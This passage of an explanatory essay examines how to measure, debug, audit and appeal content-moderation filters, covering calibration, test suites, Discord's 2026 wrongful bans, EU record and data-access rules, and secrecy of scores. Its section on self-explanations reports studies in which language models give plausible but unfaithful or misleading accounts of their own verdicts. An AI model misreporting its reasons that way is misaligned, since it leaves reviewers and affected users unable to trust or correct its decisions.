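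The method fails when calibration drifts, and it can fail without warning. If spammers found a wording that lowered the scores of 1,000 posts from 0.90 to 0.02, the filter would accept all of them, but the calculation would count only 20 misses. In the million-post example, estimated recall would fall from 90% to about 89%, while true recall would fall to about 80%.

A small random sample of human labels can correct this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes one such method, called PPI++, which estimates the share of violating items as

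average human label in the sample + λ × (average prediction for all items − average prediction in the sample).

Suppose people judge that 3% of the posts in a sample break the rules, while the filter's average score is 5% for the same sample and 6% for all posts. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 3% + (6% − 5%) = 4%. The filter's tendency to score too high cancels out because it affects both averages. In practice, testers choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is closer to zero when the predictions are less useful. The labels have to come from current traffic, or the correction will be out of date.

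Dobi and colleagues suggest using calibrated scores to compare two versions of a product. The operator uses a labelled sample to estimate how scores relate to actual violations, then applies that relationship to many more posts than people could label. This should work well if both versions attract similar posts, but not if one changes how people write.

### Selective labels

Relabelling works for posts because the evidence is still there. An employer, though, wants to know whether an applicant would have done the job well, and it never finds that out about the people it rejected. A second recruiter can reread the application, but that only tests whether two recruiters agree. Lenders have the same difficulty with people they refuse. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

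Suppose hiring software accepts 100 of 1,000 applicants and 80 of them turn out to be good employees. If 300 of the 900 rejected applicants would also have done well, the software is choosing much better than chance. If 700 would have done well, it is barely better than a lottery. The employer's records are identical in both cases. If the employer then retrains the software on the people it hired, the new version can't learn from the wrongful rejections either.

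One remedy is to accept a few rejected people at random. The employer could hire one in ten of the applicants who fell just short, see how they do, and count each as ten people. The results would apply only to borderline applicants, so to learn about those with much lower scores, the employer would have to give them a chance of acceptance too. An employer that kept only the verdicts couldn't identify the borderline group, so it would have to choose from everyone it had rejected, including people with no relevant qualifications.

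The ethical objection to accepting cases at random depends on who bears the risk. If the number of jobs is fixed, each person hired by lottery takes the place of someone who scored higher, although near the threshold a lottery may be at least as fair as the cut-off. A borrower who gets a loan at random and can't repay it may be worse off than if the lender had refused. Randomly accepting posts that are probably abusive exposes other users to them. Letting through even a few dangerous questions about biological weapons could be indefensible. Staff can instead read a sample of the blocked questions to estimate how many were harmless without answering them.

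### Test suites

Outsiders who can submit items to a filter can write test cases with known answers instead of waiting for real items. HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, is an early example for hate speech. It contains 3,728 short texts grouped into 29 tests, one of which checks whether a filter accepts posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. Google's Perspective often failed that test. Multilingual HateCheck extended the approach to ten more languages in 2022. XSTest, from 2023, applies it to AI models that refuse requests. It contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones.

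These suites can reveal a specific weakness with very few items, but they can't measure an error rate on real traffic. A filter that fails 30% of the cases in a suite doesn't necessarily get 30% of real posts wrong, because suites consist of cases chosen as likely to cause errors. Developers can also train on public suites, which inflates later results.

Most test suites need only a yes-or-no verdict, so outsiders can use them on almost any filter. If the operator also provides scores, testers can find weaknesses that haven't yet caused an error. For example, changing the nationality in a harmless sentence might raise its score from 0.30 to 0.75. With a rejection threshold of 0.80, the filter would correctly allow both versions, even though the second came close to rejection.

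## Tracing one wrong decision to its cause

An error rate shows how often a filter goes wrong. To find out why, an engineer usually has to start from a single case. Suppose a beekeeper writes a twenty-sentence post about clearing a wasps' nest, and a social network's filter removes it as a violent threat. The seventh sentence reads "I waited until dark and killed every one of them", and the twelfth reads "If they come back, they know what to expect." The filter rejects posts that score 0.5 or above, and this one scored 0.95. The beekeeper complains, and an engineer has to find the cause.

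### Seven possible causes

The classifier may not be at fault. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) point out in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that problems with automated decisions often start outside the model, for example in the model's purpose or the assumptions behind its design. Here, the site's rule may forbid any description of killing, even of pests. The people who labelled the training examples may have marked harmless posts about pest control as threats. Someone may have lowered the threshold or updated the model. The filter may have received the post without the rest of its beekeeping thread. A data join, which attaches information from another database, may have added a different user's history of violations. Or a second filter may have removed the post.

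| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | Show the post and the written rule to reviewers who don't know the verdict | They reject it too |
| Wrong training labels | Find similar training examples, correct their labels and retrain | Harmless examples had the wrong label, and the score falls after retraining |
| Shifted threshold | Compare the stored score with earlier thresholds | The same score used to pass |
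| Model update | Score the stored post with older versions | Older versions give it a much lower score |
| Missing context | Add the rest of the thread and score it again | The score falls |
| Faulty data join | Compare the stored input with the original records | The filter received someone else's data |
| Another filter | Read the log of each stage | This filter accepted the post, or never saw it |

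The logs and the stored input are worth checking first because both checks are quick, and studying how a model scored a post is pointless if it received the wrong data. Retraining is the slowest test and the easiest to misread. Equally accurate versions of a filter can disagree about a single post, so the engineer should retrain several times before concluding that the corrected labels changed the decision.

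Causes can also combine. A model update might raise a post's score from 0.44 to 0.48 in the same week that someone lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45. Together the two changes would cause the post to be rejected, though neither would have done so alone.

### Why a bare verdict slows the search

If the logs and the input are in order, the engineer will want to know which part of the post caused the rejection. The obvious test is to delete one sentence at a time and rerun the filter. The table shows possible results.

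| Deleted | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | reject |
| Sentence 7 | 0.68 | reject |
| Sentence 12 | 0.84 | reject |
| Any one of the other 18 | 0.95 | reject |
| Sentences 7 and 12 | 0.36 | accept |

These figures assume that an empty post has log-odds of −2 and that each sentence adds a fixed amount: 2.2 for sentence 7, 1.3 for sentence 12 and 0.08 for each of the others. The total is 2.94, which corresponds to a score of 0.95.

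An engineer who sees only verdicts gets the same one whichever of the twenty sentences she deletes. Deleting two sentences at a time would find the cause, but only one of the 190 possible pairs changes the verdict. If she can see scores, she can identify sentence 7 and then sentence 12 from the twenty single deletions.

The engineer can use verdicts more cleverly by going through the post in order and permanently deleting each sentence if the filter still rejects what remains. This also takes twenty tests, but the result depends on where the engineer starts. Working from the top deletes sentences 1 to 10, including sentence 7, which mattered most, and leaves sentences 11 to 20, which the filter rejects with a score just above 0.5. Working from the bottom leaves only sentence 7.

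An engineer who sees only verdicts can also blame the wrong model update. Suppose four monthly versions of a filter give another post scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.46 and 0.51. The verdict changes with the fourth version, so the engineer would look for a fault there. But the third version raised the score by 0.34, and the fourth by only 0.05.

Even with scores, deletion tests aren't fully reliable, because real sentences don't contribute to the result separately. If two sentences make the same threat, deleting either one may hardly change the score. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper that reviews earlier experiments, describes further problems with language models. A model may still label a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling, yet removing a comma can unexpectedly change its answer. Deletions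 can also leave unnatural text that the model handles differently. Rewriting sentence 7 as "I waited until dark and removed the nest" would be a useful second test.

### Running the decision again

All these tests depend on repeating the original decision. The engineer needs the post as the filter received it, before any later edits, and any data that other systems attached to it. The engineer also needs the same versions of the model, the threshold and the written policy. For a language model, the engineer needs the exact prompt too, since Hu found that small changes to it can alter the verdict.

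To store all this, the platform has to keep material that its users may have deleted, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything raises concerns about privacy and surveillance. If the model belongs to a supplier, the platform may be unable to keep it. Once the supplier withdraws the old version, a score that the platform stored at the time may be the only evidence of how close the decision was.

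Even with everything in place, a language model can give different answers to the same input. Operators can reduce the variation by making the model always choose the most likely next word, but some variation can remain because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which word that is.

Suppose a filter rejects a post in one run out of ten. If an engineer runs it ten more times, the filter has a 35% chance of accepting the post every time. The engineer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one rejection. Five scores could be more useful than 29 verdicts. If they all fell between 0.40 and 0.48, just below the threshold, random variation could easily explain the original rejection. If they were all about 0.05, the filter probably received something different the first time.

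### Explanations that a model writes for its own verdict

If the filter is a language model, the engineer can ask it why it rejected the post. The model's reply might be that the post describes killing people at night. This could be the real cause or only a reasonable-sounding justification. Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

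Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model's explanation of its own verdict is faithful to how it reached that verdict. They argue that the model produces the explanation in the same way as any other text, without access to the process that produced the verdict. Asking for an explanation can also change the verdict, so an explanation from a later run may not apply to the original verdict. They cite studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

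The best evidence on the other side comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or a person earns more than $50,000. Five other models then saw each question and answer and predicted the first model's answer to a similar question, in most tasks one with no more than two details changed. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If *A* is the share of predictions that were right, the benefit is

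(*A*_with − *A*_without) / (1 − *A*_without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered. If accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, for example, the benefit would be 30%.

Across the 18 models, the benefit ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that an observer lacks, contrary to what Herrewijnen and colleagues argue.

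But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Small models gave the most misleading explanations, but among the commercial models there was no clear trend with size, so newer models won't necessarily be more faithful.

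The experiment used short descriptions with a few listed facts, such as age and occupation. A social media post can break the rules in many more ways, so explanations of moderation decisions may well be less reliable. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) gives an example closer to the beekeeper's case. A Llama model classified a text as toxic, listed its reasons and indicated that they were sufficient. When the researchers asked what information from outside the text was needed to justify the classification, it gave new reasons. An engineer who had seen only the first answer would have thought the list was complete.

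A model's explanation is therefore most useful as a suggestion to test. If the explanation is that sentence 7 caused the rejection, the engineer can delete that sentence and run the filter again. In the worked example, the score would fall from 0.95 to 0.68, which supports the explanation. If the engineer could see only the verdict, the same test would seem to refute the explanation, because the filter would still reject the post. Mayne and colleagues also compared only yes-or-no answers, so their test could not detect when an explanation correctly identified something that changed the model's confidence but not its answer.

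### Discord's wrongful bans

In a large case from 2026, a fault outside the classifier lasted for weeks. On 7 July, the chat service Discord announced that a bug had led it to ban people for posting harmless images. Its support team said the bug had affected about 8,200 accounts between May and the previous week, and another 200 over the weekend just ended. The chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, put the first figure at about 8,000.

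The weekend bans involved images with grids, such as chessboards and screenshots of the inventory in the game Minecraft. One user said Discord had permanently suspended their account for child sexual abuse material after they posted a Minecraft screenshot, as Dellinger (2026) reports in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*.

GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes much of the company's explanation. Discord compares images with known harmful material and flags close matches. It accepts that matches can be wrong, so staff are supposed to review each one before the company acts. The system is meant to pause the user's uploads during the review. Because of the bug, it banned the account instead. Staff then reviewed the images and cleared the accounts, but the bug also stopped the system from lifting the bans.

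Discord's human reviewers had therefore got these cases right, although nobody outside the company could tell. In *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), Windows Central found it hard to imagine that a person had looked at a Minecraft inventory and decided on a ban. Many users blamed AI. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can make a problem appear to be in the wrong place. Here, people who could see only the ban suspected the reviewers or the model.

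Users seem to have found the fault before the company did. According to Windows Central, the controversy began when one user posted publicly about the grid images. Discord's statement followed about a week of user reports, according to a summary from The Verge in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). The final weekend, with about 100 bans a day, was not unusually busy. Even if the bans began on 1 May, 8,200 of them would average more than 120 a day. The grid bans probably attracted attention because users could see what the images had in common.

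Discord said it "should have caught this sooner", but in the explanation that GMX and Windows Central quote, it didn't say why it hadn't. It didn't mention appeals there either, so it isn't clear how many users appealed or what happened when they did. The company could have found the problem on the first day with a daily search for accounts that its reviewers had cleared but that were still banned.

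The larger failure came after the match, when the system imposed the wrong penalty and then ignored the reviewer's decision, so showing users or reviewers a score would not have prevented these bans. A similarity score might help explain why grids matched harmful images, which the quoted statement leaves open. Discord says it has reinstated everyone affected, but according to Windows Central, X users dispute this in a correction attached to the company's post.

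### What a record must preserve

Cobbe and colleagues propose that organisations make automated decisions "reviewable" by keeping enough information for someone to examine the whole process later. They borrow the idea from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision, not whether they would have made the same one. The researchers divide the process into four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. For the beekeeper's post, commissioning records would show why the rule covers pests, model-building records would show who labelled the training examples, and decision-making records would show what the filter received and did.

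They don't recommend recording everything. To be useful, information should be accurate, understandable, relevant to the person asking, and no more detailed than necessary. An engineer might need the model version and the attached data, while the rule and the sentence that triggered it would help the beekeeper more.

Their framework does not specify what the record of a single decision should look like. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes that such a record should contain the answers to ten questions, so that a later reader can explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. Brandes then checked whether the EU's database of moderation decisions has fields for these answers, and whether 25 real entries from 25 platforms included them.

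| Question | Can the EU format hold the answer? | Entries answering fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the claim, and who made it? | partly | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Why wasn't the answer already settled? | no | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| What was the evidence? | yes | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Who or what decided? | yes | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | yes | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| What was the outcome, and where and for how long does it apply? | yes | 25 | 0 | 0 |
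| What does the outcome not establish? | partly | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| What must stay true for the outcome to stand? | no | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | no | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | no | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The format has fields for full answers to four questions and partial answers to two, but none for the other four. Platforms could have used the free-text fields for those four, but only two of the 25 entries addressed any of them. One described a user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which at least signals some doubt. The other told a host how to resume offering short-term stays.

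Having a field doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. In 18 of the 25 entries, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform filled in the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

A score close to the threshold would be one reason a case wasn't already settled, but the EU format has no field for the score, so someone studying the database can see that a decision was automated but not whether it was borderline.

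The study covers only 25 entries, 23 of them from a single day. A language model graded the entries and Brandes, the only author, checked the grades, but no second person graded them independently. The finding that four questions went almost entirely unanswered is probably sound, because a keyword search covering three of them and one other question agreed with the grades in 93 of 95 cases. The figures for evidence and rules are less certain, because a stricter reading of what counts as a specific explanation reduces the number of full answers to each from seven to one. The missing information about challenges is also less serious than it looks, because the law requires platforms to include it in the notice they send the user, which Brandes didn't examine.

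Even the recorded category may not identify the rule that a platform applied. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, note that platforms choose one of 17 broad categories in the database, and some of them overlap. For example, age restrictions appear under both the protection of minors and the catch-all category for other violations of a platform's terms. Two platforms that removed the same post under the same kind of rule could therefore record different categories and both be correct.

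### Why a complete record can still be false

Software can check that a record has no missing fields and that its parts agree, but not that it describes what happened. Brandes demonstrated this with an invented decision about how to label an item in a dataset. In the true record, one of three annotators and an earlier model prediction had disagreed with the final label. Brandes rewrote both as agreeing, described the decision as unanimous and removed the mention of remaining doubt. The false record passed all four of the study's automated checks. Nobody could have detected the change from the record alone, but comparing it with the annotation system's log would have exposed it.

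A wrong decision is much easier to discover when the record of it is true. In another invented example, a rule applied only to changes made after a clinical trial had started recruiting patients, but the system applied it to an earlier change. This record passed the same checks, but it contained both dates and the rule, so a careful reader could spot the mistake.

People do falsify records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues altering records. In one case, records were altered in bulk before an audit and changed back afterwards.

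A record can also be false without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a platform doesn't store scores, and its appeals software fills in the missing number by running the current model. The beekeeper's file might then show a score of 0.30 beside a rejection, although the filter gave the post 0.95 at the time. The engineer would look for a fault in the threshold or the software that carries out verdicts, when the fault was in the old model. A platform can avoid this by saving the score and model version when the filter makes its decision, and by labelling any later score as new.

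## Whether scores should be kept secret

An operator that stores its scores doesn't have to show them to anyone. Most keep them private, and some of their reasons are good.

### The operators' case

The strongest reason for keeping scores secret is that people who break the rules on purpose gain more from seeing them than honest users do. An ordinary user may have one post rejected in a year and would learn little about the filter from a single score, while a spam business that sends thousands of messages could learn from thousands of scores. Hiding scores makes a filter harder to probe, although it doesn't prevent probing. An operator that faces professional spammers every day may find that well worth doing.

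Precise reasons carry the same risk, and they can also expose other people. If a marketplace closes an account because it shares a bank card with a known fraudster, a full explanation would reveal something about the fraudster to the account holder. If a platform removes a post after a complaint, the wording of the reason may reveal who complained. Vendors also worry that competitors could learn a lot about a product from enough of its scores.

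Many people would also misunderstand the score. Someone who sees 0.97 will probably think there is a 97% chance that their post broke the rules, but the score may be far too high, as it was in Yadav's test. Uncalibrated scores would make some weak decisions look almost certain.

### What people do when they know the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard theory of gaming. It opens with the example of children from homes with many books, who tend to do well at school. If a school selected pupils by counting those books, the count would soon become useless, because parents could fill their attics with books nobody reads. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops working once people aim for it.

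The model is a game with two moves. The operator first publishes a rule *f*, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. An applicant with features *x* can then change them to *y* at a cost of *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses the *y* that maximises

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected applicant makes the cheapest change that leads to acceptance, as long as it costs less than 2. The operator wants its verdicts to match what applicants deserved before they changed anything. It can allow for gaming, for example by requiring more books than it otherwise would.

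Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms that get close to the best possible accuracy with a public rule, under a broad class of assumptions about how hard it is to change what the rule measures. On review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. It helps that some changes, such as deleting a link to malware, would defeat the spammer's purpose. Without such assumptions, though, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable, and the researchers accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary. They don't consider it a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results.

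### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens if an operator designs a rule to withstand gaming and then hides it. Applicants still try to pass but must guess how. The "price of opacity" is the operator's error rate with the rule hidden minus its error rate with the rule published, so a positive value means that secrecy has made the operator less accurate.

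Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 99, and ten applicants have each score. The 500 people with 50 points or more would repay a loan, and the others wouldn't. Anyone can add up to ten points, perhaps by opening extra credit cards, without becoming more likely to repay. The lender expects this and sets the pass mark at 60. If it publishes the mark, everyone with 50 to 59 points moves up to 60. Nobody below 50 can reach it, so the lender makes no mistakes.

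Suppose the lender hides the mark and applicants believe it is 59. Those with 49 to 58 points raise their scores to 59 and fail. Those who already have 59 do nothing, because they think they are safe, and also fail. The lender turns away 100 people who would have repaid, so the price of opacity is 10 percentage points, even though the guess was only one point too low. If applicants guess 63 instead, those with 50 to 52 points think the mark is out of reach and give up, and the price of opacity is 3 percentage points.

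| Pass mark | What applicants know | Good borrowers refused | Bad borrowers accepted | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | The mark | 0 | 0 | – |
| 60 | Nothing; they guess 59 | 100 | 0 | +10 points |
| 60 | Nothing; they guess 63 | 30 | 0 | +3 points |
| 50 | The mark | 0 | 100 | – |
| 50 | Nothing; they guess 49 | 0 | 0 | −10 points |
| 50 | Nothing; they guess 53 | 0 | 70 | −3 points |

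Secrecy helps in the lower half of the table, where the lender has made no allowance for gaming. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where hiding the rule reduced errors. They therefore argue only against hiding a rule that already includes a margin for gaming, and they don't prove that a public rule beats the best secret one. A published pass mark of 60 and a secret one of 50 can both produce no errors, but the published mark makes 100 good borrowers collect points they shouldn't need, and the secret mark fails once applicants learn it.

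The example assumes that points separate good borrowers from bad ones perfectly, that everyone can add the same number of points, and that the lender knows this number. It also assumes that all applicants make the same guess and aim exactly at it. This last assumption exaggerates the harm, because an applicant unsure of the mark would probably aim a few points higher. Even if the lender publishes the rule, applicants may not respond sensibly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) criticises the usual assumption that applicants are perfectly informed and rational, and cites evidence that people sometimes put effort into changing the wrong thing.

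Ghalme and colleagues also simulated the effect of secrecy using 20,222 loan records from the peer-to-peer lending site Prosper. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With very few results to learn from, about half the qualified applicants lost loans they would have received under a published rule. People with few connections on the site were especially disadvantaged. One user would have been approved, but nearly all of their contacts had been refused, so in the simulation they changed their application and lost the loan. The applicants' responses were simulated, and the decisions were judged against Prosper's own risk ratings, not actual repayments.

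These results matter most for loans, jobs and benefits, where honest people study the requirements and try to meet them. They matter less for social media posts. The beekeeper who wrote about the wasps' nest, for example, wasn't trying to pass a filter and so had no need to guess what it would accept. People who adjust to a social network's filter are more often the ones it is meant to stop, so secrecy is easier to defend there than in hiring.

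### Inside the company

A company can give its own testers exact scores without revealing them to spammers, though operators sometimes defend secrecy as if the only alternative were to show everyone the score. Testers need the scores to find misses, detect changes and trace faults. The main risks are that an employee leaks the scores or that the company keeps personal data for too long.

To order their queue, appeal reviewers need only a rough idea of how close each case was to the threshold. They can see the exact score after recording their own verdict. A company that buys its filter should make sure the contract entitles it to the scores, because otherwise its reviewers may know no more about a decision than the people appealing it.

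### What auditors need to see

The gaming argument is weak for outside auditors, who have no reason to evade the filter and can sign a confidentiality agreement. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of auditor access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box access reveals part of them, such as the probabilities behind an answer. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. By these definitions, an auditor who sees only verdicts has black-box access, and seeing the scores would probably count as a limited form of grey-box access.

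Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can't examine the parts of a system separately. If an AI system declines a question, for example, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. A developer that knows the test cases can also correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Documents and data help auditors trace a problem to its source. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

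*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits. It argues that they show how a system behaves and carry fewer risks than deeper access, so they should be the minimum, with stronger access where the context calls for it. The two papers are compatible because the right level of access depends on the question. An auditor can test whether a filter rejects harmless posts in Arabic more often than in English by submitting posts and recording the verdicts. But the auditor needs the scores to find out how many rejections would change if the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.85.

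Companies fear leaks, a risk that other industries already manage. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditors, who work under non-disclosure terms and conflict-of-interest rules, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors, who visit nuclear sites in person. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock version of a system and have the company run them on the real one. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors. Most of these precautions are meant to protect the model itself. A table of past scores reveals much less, so a company that could safely give auditors access to its model has little excuse for withholding the table.

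The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit and give the auditors access to relevant data. Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. In its 2026 report, FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's arguments against site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). But anyone visiting the site could see that it lacked these checks, so the case doesn't show how well auditors examine a filter that outsiders can't see.

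### Researchers' access in the EU

Article 40 of the DSA also lets independent researchers request data. They can request public data directly from the platform, but a national regulator must approve them before they can get anything else. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out this second route and lists data on content moderation systems, including logs of changes, among the data researchers may request. It doesn't mention scores by name, but the wording seems broad enough to include them. A platform's commercial concerns don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can lead to stricter conditions, such as making researchers analyse the data in a secure environment without taking a copy.

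In principle, this answers most of the operators' objections, but hardly anyone has been able to use it. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The following February, the Irish regulator replied that the application had failed five of seven conditions, including proof of security and confidentiality, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September they had still approved none, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

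In the talk, Weller also explained why applying is so hard. Researchers need a data-protection assessment, recognised security standards and a separate application for each platform. They also have to guess what data a platform stores, because the data catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial. Someone who wants moderation scores may not know whether the platform kept them. Platforms argued that their data was too sensitive to entrust to researchers, though Weller noted that they regularly sell such data.

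Even if Article 40 worked well, it would leave out many filters. The rules for very large services apply to those that reach about 10% of the EU population each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to this group in August 2026. An employer's screening software or a city's benefit checks would not normally qualify.

### The person rejected, and everyone else

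A score is less useful than it seems for someone whose post or application the filter rejected. Even at a calibrated score of 0.99, some rejections are wrong, and the score might persuade someone whose post was acceptable that an appeal is hopeless. Writers also know what they meant, which is information the filter lacks, so someone who thinks a rejection was wrong should probably appeal whatever the score.

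Knowing which rule a post broke and which sentence triggered the filter helps the post's author more than knowing the score. In the EU, calling a scoring method a trade secret doesn't automatically excuse an organisation from explaining an automated decision.

The public has little use for individual scores, and publishing them could embarrass the people concerned. Aggregate figures are safer and more informative. A platform could publish the share of its rejections that scored just above the threshold and how often reviewers found those rejections wrong. Neither figure would much help a spammer get a particular message through the filter.

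### Partial disclosure

An operator could replace the exact score with a confidence band. If the threshold is 0.80, it might call rejections scored below 0.90 "close" and the rest "clear". This reveals much less than the exact score, but the labels can mislead. If scores were calibrated and evenly spread, about 15% of the "close" rejections would be wrong, and so would 5% of the "clear" ones. Instead of calling the second group clear, the operator could more honestly tell people that reviewers find about one in twenty such decisions wrong. It would have to measure that rate on real cases and update it whenever the model changed. It could also show bands only for rejected items, since knowing that an item only just passed would especially help anyone trying to stay just below the threshold.

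A platform could release a sample of old scores, without personal details, after replacing the model that produced them. This would help researchers and the public more than the person rejected, since an applicant who needs a loan this month can't wait for the platform to replace its model. The delay protects the new model only to the extent that it differs from the old one, and successive versions may be similar.

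Giving reasons without scores is usually the best compromise for the person affected, though some reasons are safer to reveal than others. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) distinguishes improvement, which changes features that cause someone to be qualified, from gaming, which changes features that merely go along with being qualified. A lender that tells applicants to pay off their debts gets safer borrowers, but one that reveals a preference for people with three credit cards just encourages applicants to open more cards. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people choose between improvement and gaming based on how difficult each is and how well it works. If improvement is very difficult, everyone who acts games the rule, and moving the threshold doesn't change that. An operator that is afraid to reveal its reasons may therefore be relying on features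 that are too easy to fake.

In moderation, telling the beekeeper that sentence 7 looked like a threat lets them reword it, but the same explanation could help someone disguise a real threat. This risk is usually acceptable, because the filter can check the new version and other users can still report it. It is harder to accept for questions about biological weapons, where one miss could be disastrous. For those questions, an AI company could reasonably tell the user only which subject triggered the block, and keep the precise reason and the score for its own reviewers and auditors.

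## Notice and appeal: what a rejected person can contest

To appeal, a person has to learn of the rejection, understand the reasons and write a reply. They then wait for a second review, usually by the organisation that made the first decision, and some can take the dispute to an outside body. Information missing at an early step makes every later step harder. If the beekeeper is told only that their post about wasps "breaks our rules", they can't know what to argue, and their appeal gives the reviewer no information beyond the post itself.

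### Notice and reasons

A notice should identify what the filter rejected. This is simple for a single post, but "your account breaks our rules" could refer to any post from the last ten years, a profile photo or another account registered to the same phone number. The notice should also name the specific rule. If it mentions only "violence", a beekeeper who wrote about killing wasps might explain that the description wasn't graphic, when the filter had treated "they know what to expect" as a threat. If the notice said the post was rejected as a threat, the beekeeper could explain that "they" meant the wasps.

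Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the restriction and how long it lasts, the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the law or rule that the item broke and why, and the ways to challenge the decision. It must be specific enough for the user to appeal effectively, so "breaks our rules" is not enough. Platforms don't owe reasons to people who send deceptive advertising in bulk, and they don't have to give anyone a score.

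Critics say platforms often ignore this duty. In a complaint against YouTube, the German civil-rights group GFF argues that the company systematically gives only generic explanations, which refer to its terms or to national law without discussing the case. Users then often can't tell why YouTube suspended their account.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, heard similar complaints about Meta. The board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes more than 750 public comments, largely from people who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so we can't tell from the comments how common such bans are.

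Looking up the rules doesn't always help, because they can conflict. Meta gives accounts a "strike" for many violations, and the penalties grow as strikes accumulate. The Oversight Board found one Meta page where five strikes could lead to a 30-day restriction on creating content, and another where the same restriction began at ten. A strike count is a kind of score, and users who don't know the threshold can't tell how close they are to a ban.

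### What the user can add

The user's reply is often the only new information in an appeal. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms, except those run by small companies, to give users at least six months to complain free of charge. The article doesn't guarantee that the complaint form will have room for an explanation. The Board wants users to be able to see the rule and its exceptions while they write their reasons. It also suggests letting users attach tags, such as "it's satire", to an appeal.

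Some appeals depend on facts that a reviewer can't find in the posts. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, over alleged child exploitation material. Constantin reports that hackers had taken over the accounts. A reviewer who looked only at the posts might well have agreed with the ban, because the mistake was about who had posted them. Login records could have helped, but Rodney needed a way to get someone to check them. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until *The New York Times* intervened.

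A score would not have helped Rodney. If the material was as bad as alleged, the filter may have been rightly confident about it.

### When a second review repeats the first

A second review is useful only if it can reach a different answer for a good reason. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 100 posts, all 100 authors appeal, and the platform sends the appeals to another model that makes mistakes on 10% of ordinary posts. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the second model would repeat about 10 of the 100 errors. But if both models learned from the same labelled examples, the second might repeat 60.

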